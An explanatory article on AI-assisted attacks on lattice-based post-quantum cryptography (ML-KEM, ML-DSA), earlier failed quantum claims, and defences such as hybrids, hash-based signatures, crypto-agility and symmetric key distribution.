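| 512 | 2 | 2^256 | 2^324 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 2^512 | 2^400 |
| 256 | 4 | 2^256 | 2^1,024 |

Raising the degree and raising the rank protect equally well against an attacker who ignores the structure. Against the new attack, raising the rank adds a lot of security, while raising the degree adds little. ML-KEM's designers happened to raise the rank.

The real attack is much slower than in this example. With the help of AI models, CIRG estimated that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512 or the smallest version of ML-DSA, under assumptions that favour the attacker. By the physical limits described earlier, all the matter in the observable universe could not have performed that many operations since the Big Bang. The best older attacks on these standards are also impractical, but they need vastly less computation. According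 to Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers*, Cloudflare found in an analysis published on 1 December that the new attack would need more resources than our galaxy contains.

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a post for the security company Trail of Bits, also stresses that the standards use degrees of at most 1,024, while the attack gains an advantage only at extremely large degrees. The size of the errors and the number that takes the place of 17 also strongly affect whether the attack succeeds. He advised people who already use the standards to do nothing for now.

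Anthropic said that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the company calling it "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future". Anthropic still considered ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available. Nobody had proved that structured lattices are hard, so confidence in them relied partly on attackers' failure to exploit the structure. The result weakens that reason for confidence without making any key in use less safe against known attacks.

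CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future, but does not know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. A high rank may not be a permanent defence either. *Beyond LWE* (2026) describes an older result by Martin Albrecht and Amit Deo that turns a Module-LWE problem of rank k into a Ring-LWE problem, which has rank 1. The conversion raises the modulus q, which was 17 in the example, to q^k and makes the errors relatively larger. An attack on Ring-LWE that tolerated both changes would therefore also work on Module-LWE problems of higher rank.

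Encryption that allows computation on encrypted data may be more exposed to the new attack than ML-KEM is. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports Buterin's view that the results affect the efficient schemes of this kind, such as BFV and CKKS, but not the very inefficient GSW, which uses plain LWE. The attack gains most at large degrees, and BFV and CKKS typically use Ring-LWE with degrees in the thousands or tens of thousands. CIRG's figure of 2^1,000 is for the smallest versions of the two standards, not for these schemes.

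Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, knew the title of Anthropic's main paper before its release and published a hash of it so that he could later prove he had known. Aaronson reports that Michael DeBono recovered the title by having AI models generate plausible titles and checking each one against the hash. This worked because the title was too easy to guess, and it did not make the hash function any easier to invert.

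### Chen, Simon and the difficulty of checking

Two earlier, more ambitious claims about quantum computers and lattices both failed. In April 2024, Chen claimed in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* to have a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE when the errors are small enough compared with the modulus. Combined with older results, it would have found approximately shortest points in every n-dimensional lattice, to within a factor of roughly n^4.5. Nobody had known even a subexponential quantum algorithm for this. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a mistake in the ninth step. Chen could not repair it and withdrew the claim.

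In *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024), Schneier praised the reviewers for catching the flaw quickly, but asked readers to imagine how different his essay would have been if nobody had noticed it yet.

The other claim concerned the dihedral coset problem. Each register of a quantum computer holds an equal combination of two numbers, x and x + s, where x is chosen at random for each register but s is always the same. The task is to find s. This resembles the period finding in Shor's algorithm, except that each register combines only two numbers instead of a long row of evenly spaced ones. Oded Regev had shown that an efficient solution would solve lattice problems.

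In the summer of 2026, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) claimed to solve that problem efficiently. Daniel Simon's work in the 1990s had helped inspire Shor's algorithm, so cryptographers took the claim seriously. Keyfactor reports that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved about two weeks later that his argument could not lead to an efficient solution. Simon released a revised version in October, but their proof remained valid.

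Researchers have continued to make more limited progress on related problems. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (November 2026) covers a variant in which the modulus has only small prime factors.

| Claim | Lattices it covers | Running time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, April 2024 | All | Polynomial | Withdrawn because of an error |
| Simon, summer 2026 | All | Polynomial | Others proved that the argument fails |
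| Anthropic, November 2026 | Structured, with small rank | Quasi-polynomial for a fixed rank | CIRG reported no error |

Anthropic's claim is narrower than the other two and better supported. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the company also published a version of the main claims in Lean. A machine check would probably have caught a mistake like Chen's. But Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) notes that Anthropic lists places where the Lean version departs from the papers, so people still have to compare the two.

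Nobody can test the algorithm the way the attack on HAWK was tested. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports Ryan's remark that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they are meant for don't exist yet.

### Slightly faster attacks on ordinary computers

Attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers have also improved, at least in theory. CIRG mentions recent attacks that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and run in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks are separate from Anthropic's quantum algorithm.

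*Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026), a paper from October, shows how small such a gain can be. For problems of the same type as ML-KEM's, with N unknowns in total and a fixed rank, its method needs time and memory of about

2^((1/2 + o(1)) × N / ln ln N)

where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as N grows. The running time is subexponential because ln ln N grows without limit, but it grows extremely slowly. It is 1.8 for 512 unknowns and only 2.6 for a million. If we ignore the o(1), the bound for the 512 unknowns of ML-KEM-512 is about 2^140 steps. That is more than the 2^128 needed to try every key of AES-128, which ML-KEM-512 is supposed to match, and the method would need a similar amount of memory.

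The paper proves that the problem can be solved in less than exponential time. Such proofs matter to a designer who relies on a problem being exponentially hard at every size, but they do not by themselves make any existing key easier to find.

### Evidence in favour of unstructured lattices

The three companion papers from Anthropic suggest the opposite for plain LWE. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the four papers show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. Results that connect problems can support a cipher as Shannon suggested, by showing that anyone who broke it could also solve an older problem known to be hard.

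Anthropic also said it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. CIRG regarded the findings as "meaningful evidence" for unstructured systems. When NIST chose its standards in 2022, Aaronson asked why people did not simply accept larger keys in exchange for a less structured problem. He said he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

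Anthropic did not find an attack on plain LWE, but how informative that is depends on how thorough the models' search was, as it does when designers fail to break their own cipher. Outsiders do not know how thorough the search was, so CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

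## How to stay secure when hardness is not proved

Greater intelligence has helped attackers find faster methods, but it can also help designers choose better problems and find weaknesses before anyone depends on a scheme. Which side gains more depends largely on how the computation needed for the best attack grows with the length of the key. A slightly longer key is enough to offset some faster attacks, but against others no practical key is long enough.

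### What a better attack costs the defender

Suppose that the best attack on a cipher with an n-bit key takes 2^n steps, and the defender wants every attack to take at least 2^128 steps. If somebody finds a better attack, the defender needs a longer key:

| Steps in the best attack | Key length needed |
|---|---|
| 2^n | 128 bits |
| 2^n divided by a billion | 158 bits |
| 2^(n/2) | 256 bits |
| n^(log2 n) | about 2,500 bits |
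| n^3 | about 7 trillion bits |

Schneier (2018), in *Cryptography after the Aliens Land*, roughly estimates that each extra key bit makes encryption less than 1% more complex but doubles the work needed to break it. A billion is about 2^30, so 30 more bits offset a billionfold speed-up in attacks.

Some attacks halve the exponent, as Grover's algorithm does for key searches and Claude's attack roughly did for HAWK. The defender then needs a key twice as long. For AES this adds only about 40% more work, because the version with a 256-bit key has 14 rounds instead of 10. Doubling the key is a bigger problem for HAWK, because its purpose was to be more efficient than the alternatives.

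An attack that takes n^(log2 n) steps is much harder to defend against by increasing n. The running time of Anthropic's quantum algorithm for lattices grows roughly this fast if designers raise the degree and keep the rank fixed.

Longer keys give the defender no advantage against a polynomial-time attack such as Shor's. Doubling the length of an RSA key makes Shor's attack take about eight times as long, but with ordinary methods it also makes the owner's decryption take about eight times as long. In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues worked out a version of RSA with terabyte keys to see whether it could survive quantum computers, but it is far too cumbersome for everyday use, so the defender has to switch to a different mathematical problem.

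Designers also have to choose a key length before they know what attackers will discover. CIRG advises organizations to use the highest security level each application can support, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This protects them against many modest improvements in attacks, but not against a polynomial-time attack.

More intelligence therefore favours the designer as long as attacks remain exponential. It also helps to find attacks before a scheme becomes a standard, as Claude did with HAWK. Matthew Green, on Cryptography Engineering, thinks there could not be a better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, because the world is now choosing its new public-key schemes.

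### Why cryptographers trust messy ciphers

A public-key scheme needs a problem that is hard for everyone except the person with the private key. Green counts only a handful of mathematical problems that people have managed to use this way, including factoring, elliptic curves, lattices and error-correcting codes. Symmetric ciphers and hash functions don't need this kind of private shortcut, so their designers can make them as complicated as they like.

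If a cipher only added bits together, each bit of its output would be a sum of message bits and key bits. An attacker who knew one message and its encrypted form could solve the resulting 128 equations for a 128-bit key in about two million steps. Designers prevent this by including steps that, in effect, multiply bits. If each round multiplies pairs of bits, the equations can contain products of two key bits after one round, four after two rounds, and all 128 after seven. The key bits can be multiplied together in 2^128 different combinations, so the attacker may be unable even to write the equations down.

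Schneier considered whether aliens might have enough mathematical theory to break every encryption algorithm. He thought they might break public-key cryptography because it is all number theory. But he called symmetric cryptography "so much nonlinear muddle" and found its complete defeat unimaginable. He suggested that designers could, for example, use a version of AES with 512-bit keys and 128 rounds. AI Frontiers quotes his remark and adds that an input can be thoroughly scrambled in so many ways that it would be very surprising if tricks existed to undo them all.

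This argument is reasonable, but it is not a proof. People call a cipher messy when they cannot see structure in it, and a more intelligent attacker might see some. Ron Rivest designed the hash function MD5 in 1991 as a sequence of 64 scrambling steps. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found pairs of inputs with the same output by working out how small differences between two inputs could spread through the steps and then cancel. A forger can use such a pair to get a harmless document signed, then attach the signature to a harmful one. MD5 remained hard to invert, though. An inversion attack that Yu Sasaki and Kazumaro Aoki published in 2009 still took about 2^123 steps, barely fewer than trial and error.

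Adding rounds helps against attacks that trace patterns through a cipher, as Wang's did through a hash function, but it would do little against a method for inverting any circuit. If such a method took S^3 steps for a circuit of S gates, going from 10 rounds of AES to 128 would make the attack only about 2,000 times slower. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, and the variety of possible ciphers would not protect against it because it would work on all of them. *How to Respond* (Knodel, 2026) points out that even a proof that P equals NP would leave open how efficiently anyone could solve NP problems.

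### Combining schemes

A designer who does not know which problem will turn out to be easy can use several at once. Schneier recommends hybrids, which combine algorithms so that security depends on the strongest one. Suppose the merchant and her partner agree on one secret number using elliptic curves and another using ML-KEM. They put both numbers through a hash function and use the output as their key. An attacker who works out one number still has to find the other. Adding the elliptic-curve exchange to the middle version of ML-KEM increases the amount of data sent by less than 3%, based on the sizes Patton and Schwabe give.

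When a message is signed with two schemes, the recipient must accept it only if both signatures are valid. If either one is enough, a forger only has to break the weaker scheme.

If each of two schemes has a 5% chance of failing while the secret matters, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. A shared flaw can make that chance much higher. One discovery might break two lattice schemes, so CIRG encourages hybrids whose components come from different branches of mathematics. Even so, a large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve part of a hybrid with ML-KEM, leaving only ML-KEM to protect the key. If public-key encryption is impossible, every hybrid made only of public-key schemes will fail.

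Experts disagree about whether the second scheme is worth having. The cr.yp.to blog quotes a supporter of using ML-KEM alone, who argued that typical cases of its underlying problem are proved to be as hard as the worst cases, at least for large sizes. RSA and elliptic curves never had such a proof. But the proof gives no protection if the worst cases also turn out to be easy. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommended hybrids after Anthropic published its lattice papers. Governments also differ. *A Guide to International Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Schaumann, 2025) reports that NIST had not officially approved any hybrid algorithm, although companies already used them widely.

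### Signatures made from hash functions

A signature needs no trapdoor, so designers can build one from a hash function alone. Leslie Lamport described the simplest method in 1979. Suppose the merchant will later have to sign either "buy" or "sell":

1. She picks two long random numbers, one for each word, keeps them secret and publishes their hashes.
2. To sign "buy", she reveals the number for "buy".
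3. Anyone can hash that number and compare the result with the hash she published.

To forge "sell", an attacker has to find a number that hashes to the other published value. For a longer message, the merchant first hashes it to 256 bits and then uses a separate pair of numbers for each bit. If each number is 32 bytes, her signature takes 8,192 bytes. She can use these numbers only once, because signing a second message would reveal more of them and let a forger combine parts of the two signatures.

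Merkle found a way to publish a single hash that covers many of these one-time keys. The merchant hashes the keys in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one value is left. With 1,024 keys, she adds only ten hashes to a signature to prove that its key was among them. NIST's standard SLH-DSA builds on this idea, with so many keys that the signer can pick one at random without recording which ones have been used. NIST approved it in 2024 as a backup for ML-DSA that relies on different mathematics, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*.

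These schemes rely on the weakest possible kind of assumption, since John Rompel proved in 1990 that secure signatures exist if one-way functions do, and they cannot exist otherwise. A particular hash function may still fail, as MD5 did. The signatures are also large, with SLH-DSA's smallest taking 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher, told people to prefer them anyway after the lattice papers appeared. The Block reports that he called the resources needed for the new attack "galactic" but warned that "history points to large constants melting". The more serious limit is that hash-based signatures can only prove who sent a message, not hide its contents.

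### Replacing a broken algorithm

Designers can also prepare for failure by making algorithms easy to replace, which the industry calls crypto-agility. In an agile system, the operator can change the cipher without rebuilding the software around it. Replacing algorithms is difficult in practice because many applications and devices come with their own cryptography, which an organization has to update separately for each one, as the security company QuSecure told MeriTalk. New algorithms have taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use, according to a NIST estimate cited by AI Frontiers.

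InfoCom's *Η NSA ζητεί άμεση επιτάχυνση της μετάβασης στη μετακβαντική κρυπτογραφία* (2026) describes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that the signature algorithms devices use to check their built-in software may be difficult or impossible to upgrade after purchase. The same signatures usually protect updates, so an attacker who could forge them could install a malicious update before the owner installs the fix. Hash-based signatures suit this task well because updates are infrequent and a few extra kilobytes matter little.

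The operator also needs a backup scheme to switch to. NIST has chosen HQC, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes, in case ML-KEM proves weak, and Schaumann expects the standard in 2027. According to Free Press Journal, CIRG wants NIST to prioritize more diverse public-key schemes, even if they are less efficient.

Supporting several algorithms is also risky, because an attacker may get two computers to use the weakest one they share. In 2015 researchers demonstrated such an attack, called Logjam. Many web servers still supported 512-bit keys because of old US export rules, and an attacker on the network could trick modern browsers into accepting them. An algorithm is therefore not fully replaced until everyone refuses to use it.

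### Traffic that attackers have already recorded

Replacing a cipher cannot protect messages that an attacker has already copied. An intelligence agency can record encrypted traffic today, store it, and read it once somebody finds a fast enough attack. If the merchant changes ciphers next year, any copies of this year's letters will still be encrypted with the old one.

Signatures are safer in this respect. Cloudflare's *NIST's pleasant post-quantum surprise* (2022) explains that most signatures on the internet are short-lived, so it is enough to replace them before attackers can forge them. Someone who learns to forge a website's signature in 2040 cannot go back and impersonate the site in 2030.

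A rule associated with the mathematician Michele Mosca shows how much time defenders have. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years until the new encryption is in place, and z the number of years until an attack works. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep each record private for 25 years after sending it, replacing its encryption takes 10 years, and an attack on the current encryption arrives in 20. A record sent today becomes readable five years too early, and one sent just before the replacement is finished becomes readable fifteen years too early.

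This is why companies have moved encryption to post-quantum schemes before signatures. By late October 2025, most human traffic through Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption. Recordings of that traffic are safe from Shor's algorithm, but they depend on ML-KEM staying secure for as long as the contents matter. A hybrid gives better protection because an attacker has to break both parts during that time.

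In December 2026, the NSA urged operators of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum schemes. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected encryption already in use. It also warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A US official said the warning concerned a discovery separate from the lattice papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

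The NSA and two other agencies also said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had been briefed and sounded more alarmed. The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* reports that he advised people to assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves was vulnerable. Without the details, outsiders cannot tell whether somewhat longer keys would be enough or whether the old schemes must be replaced.

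### Living without public-key encryption

If every public-key encryption scheme failed, people could still use symmetric ciphers, but they would need another way to share keys. Meeting in person works for a few correspondents, but 1,000 people would need 499,500 keys, one for each pair, to write to each other privately.

A central server reduces this to one key per person. When the merchant wants to write to her partner, the server creates a new key and sends each of them a copy, encrypted with the key it already shares with that person. Schneier notes that Kerberos, a login system from the 1980s, used only symmetric cryptography, and that the GSM mobile phone standard distributed keys this way on a large scale. He thought people could register in person, perhaps in the shop where they buy a phone.

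In September 2026 an AI Frontiers article proposed building such a system for the whole internet before anyone needs it. The article treats it as a real possibility that we live in Minicrypt, where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not. Software updates and cryptocurrencies would still work there, because they need only signatures and hashes. But nobody could write privately to a stranger using just a username or a phone number. Two users of a messaging app might have to meet and scan a code on each other's phones.

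For websites, each person would sign up with a trusted intermediary and receive a key in physical form, like a SIM card. The intermediary would send a fresh key to the person and to each website they visited. Browsers might look much the same as they do now. The author wants engineers to standardize the protocol, build it into browsers and operating systems, and decide how to govern the intermediaries while there is time to do it carefully.

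The intermediary could read everything its customers sent and forge messages in their names. Governments could use it to check people's identities or ages, or to cut somebody off. In the 1990s, the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave the government holding the key. The plan failed partly because people could use public-key encryption instead, which they could not do in Minicrypt.

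AI Frontiers suggests dividing the role among five providers with Shamir's secret sharing, so that any three could create a key but fewer could not. If each provider independently had a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be about 0.9%. The service would also keep working if two providers were offline. Placing the providers in different countries would prevent any one government from forcing three of them to cooperate, though allied governments might still act together. AI Frontiers acknowledges that the scheme would be weaker than today's end-to-end encryption, which requires no trust in any provider.

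Even if public-key encryption turns out to be secure, a government might want people to use a ready-made system of intermediaries, so the author's claim that nobody will ever have to use it seems optimistic. It would be safer to introduce the system as part of a hybrid, in which the merchant and her partner hash together a key from the intermediaries and a key from a public-key exchange. The intermediaries could not read the messages unless public-key encryption failed, and an eavesdropper who broke public-key encryption would still lack the intermediaries' key. The hybrid would also protect messages that someone records now, which a system held in reserve would not do.

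It would be especially useful if the break stayed secret, because people would have no reason to switch to the reserve system. AI Frontiers points out that intelligence agencies have tended to conceal such discoveries, and that a government might order an AI company to do the same.

If symmetric ciphers failed as well, only information-theoretic methods such as the one-time pad would remain. Schneier considers the pad unusable except for specialized purposes, because it replaces the easy problem of designing a cipher with the much harder one of delivering and guarding keys.

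### Quantum cryptography if P equals NP

If P equals NP, every ordinary one-way function can be broken, but some cryptography for quantum computers might remain secure. An attacker could find an ordinary function's input bit by bit by solving a series of problems. These problems are in NP because an ordinary computer can quickly check a proposed input by computing the function. If only a quantum computer can compute the function quickly, the problems may be outside NP, and a fast method for NP problems might not solve them.

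The output can also be a quantum state instead of a string of bits. In 2018 Zhengfeng Ji, Yi-Kai Liu and Fang Song defined pseudorandom states. A quantum computer makes such a state from a short key, and no efficient quantum test can tell it from a completely random state, even with many copies. The attacker cannot simply write the state into a question, because an exact description of n qubits takes 2^n amplitudes and measuring a copy reveals at most n bits.

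Pseudorandom states can be built from one-way functions, but William Kretschmer showed in 2021 that one-way functions might not be necessary. He described an oracle that lets quantum computers solve every problem whose solutions they can check, yet leaves pseudorandom states secure. In 2023 Kretschmer, Luowen Qian, Makrand Sinha and Avishay Tal found an oracle that makes P equal to NP but still allows a weaker kind of pseudorandom state, which is secure if the attacker gets only one copy.

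In 2024, Kretschmer, Qian and Tal went much further with an oracle relative to which P equals NP, but quantum computers can compute some functions that they cannot invert without a private key. Users could then have public-key encryption and signatures while sending only ordinary bits. In Impagliazzo's terms, this would be Algorithmica for ordinary computers and Cryptomania for quantum computers.

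Like the oracles of Baker, Gill and Solovay, these imaginary devices rule out a certain kind of proof. No argument that works with every oracle can prove that P = NP would make quantum cryptography impossible. This does not show that such cryptography exists in the real world. Kretschmer also proved that pseudorandom states cannot exist if quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem in a class called PP. These problems ask whether a program would answer "yes" for more than half of its possible random choices. Proving that the states exist would therefore require proving that some of these problems are hard for quantum computers, which nobody has done.

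In 2022 two teams, Prabhanjan Ananth, Qian and Henry Yuen, and Tomoyuki Morimae and Takashi Yamakawa, used the states to build commitments. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The merchant fixes her bid without revealing it, and cannot change it before she opens the envelope. Dominic Mayers and, separately, Hoi-Kwong Lo and H. F. Chau had proved in 1997 that every quantum commitment fails against somebody with unlimited computing power, so these commitments have to rely on a computational assumption.

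The hardware needed to use pseudorandom states is a long way off. Quantum key distribution only requires users to prepare and measure photons one at a time, and companies already sell the equipment. To make pseudorandom states, users would need quantum computers that can run long calculations on many qubits with very few errors. Many of the protocols also need a link that delivers the states intact and a memory that preserves them until the recipient uses them. Schemes that send only ordinary bits would avoid the link and memory, but both users would still need reliable quantum computers. With that hardware, strangers could agree on a secret without first sharing a key. They cannot do this with quantum key distribution unless they rely on some other unproved assumption.
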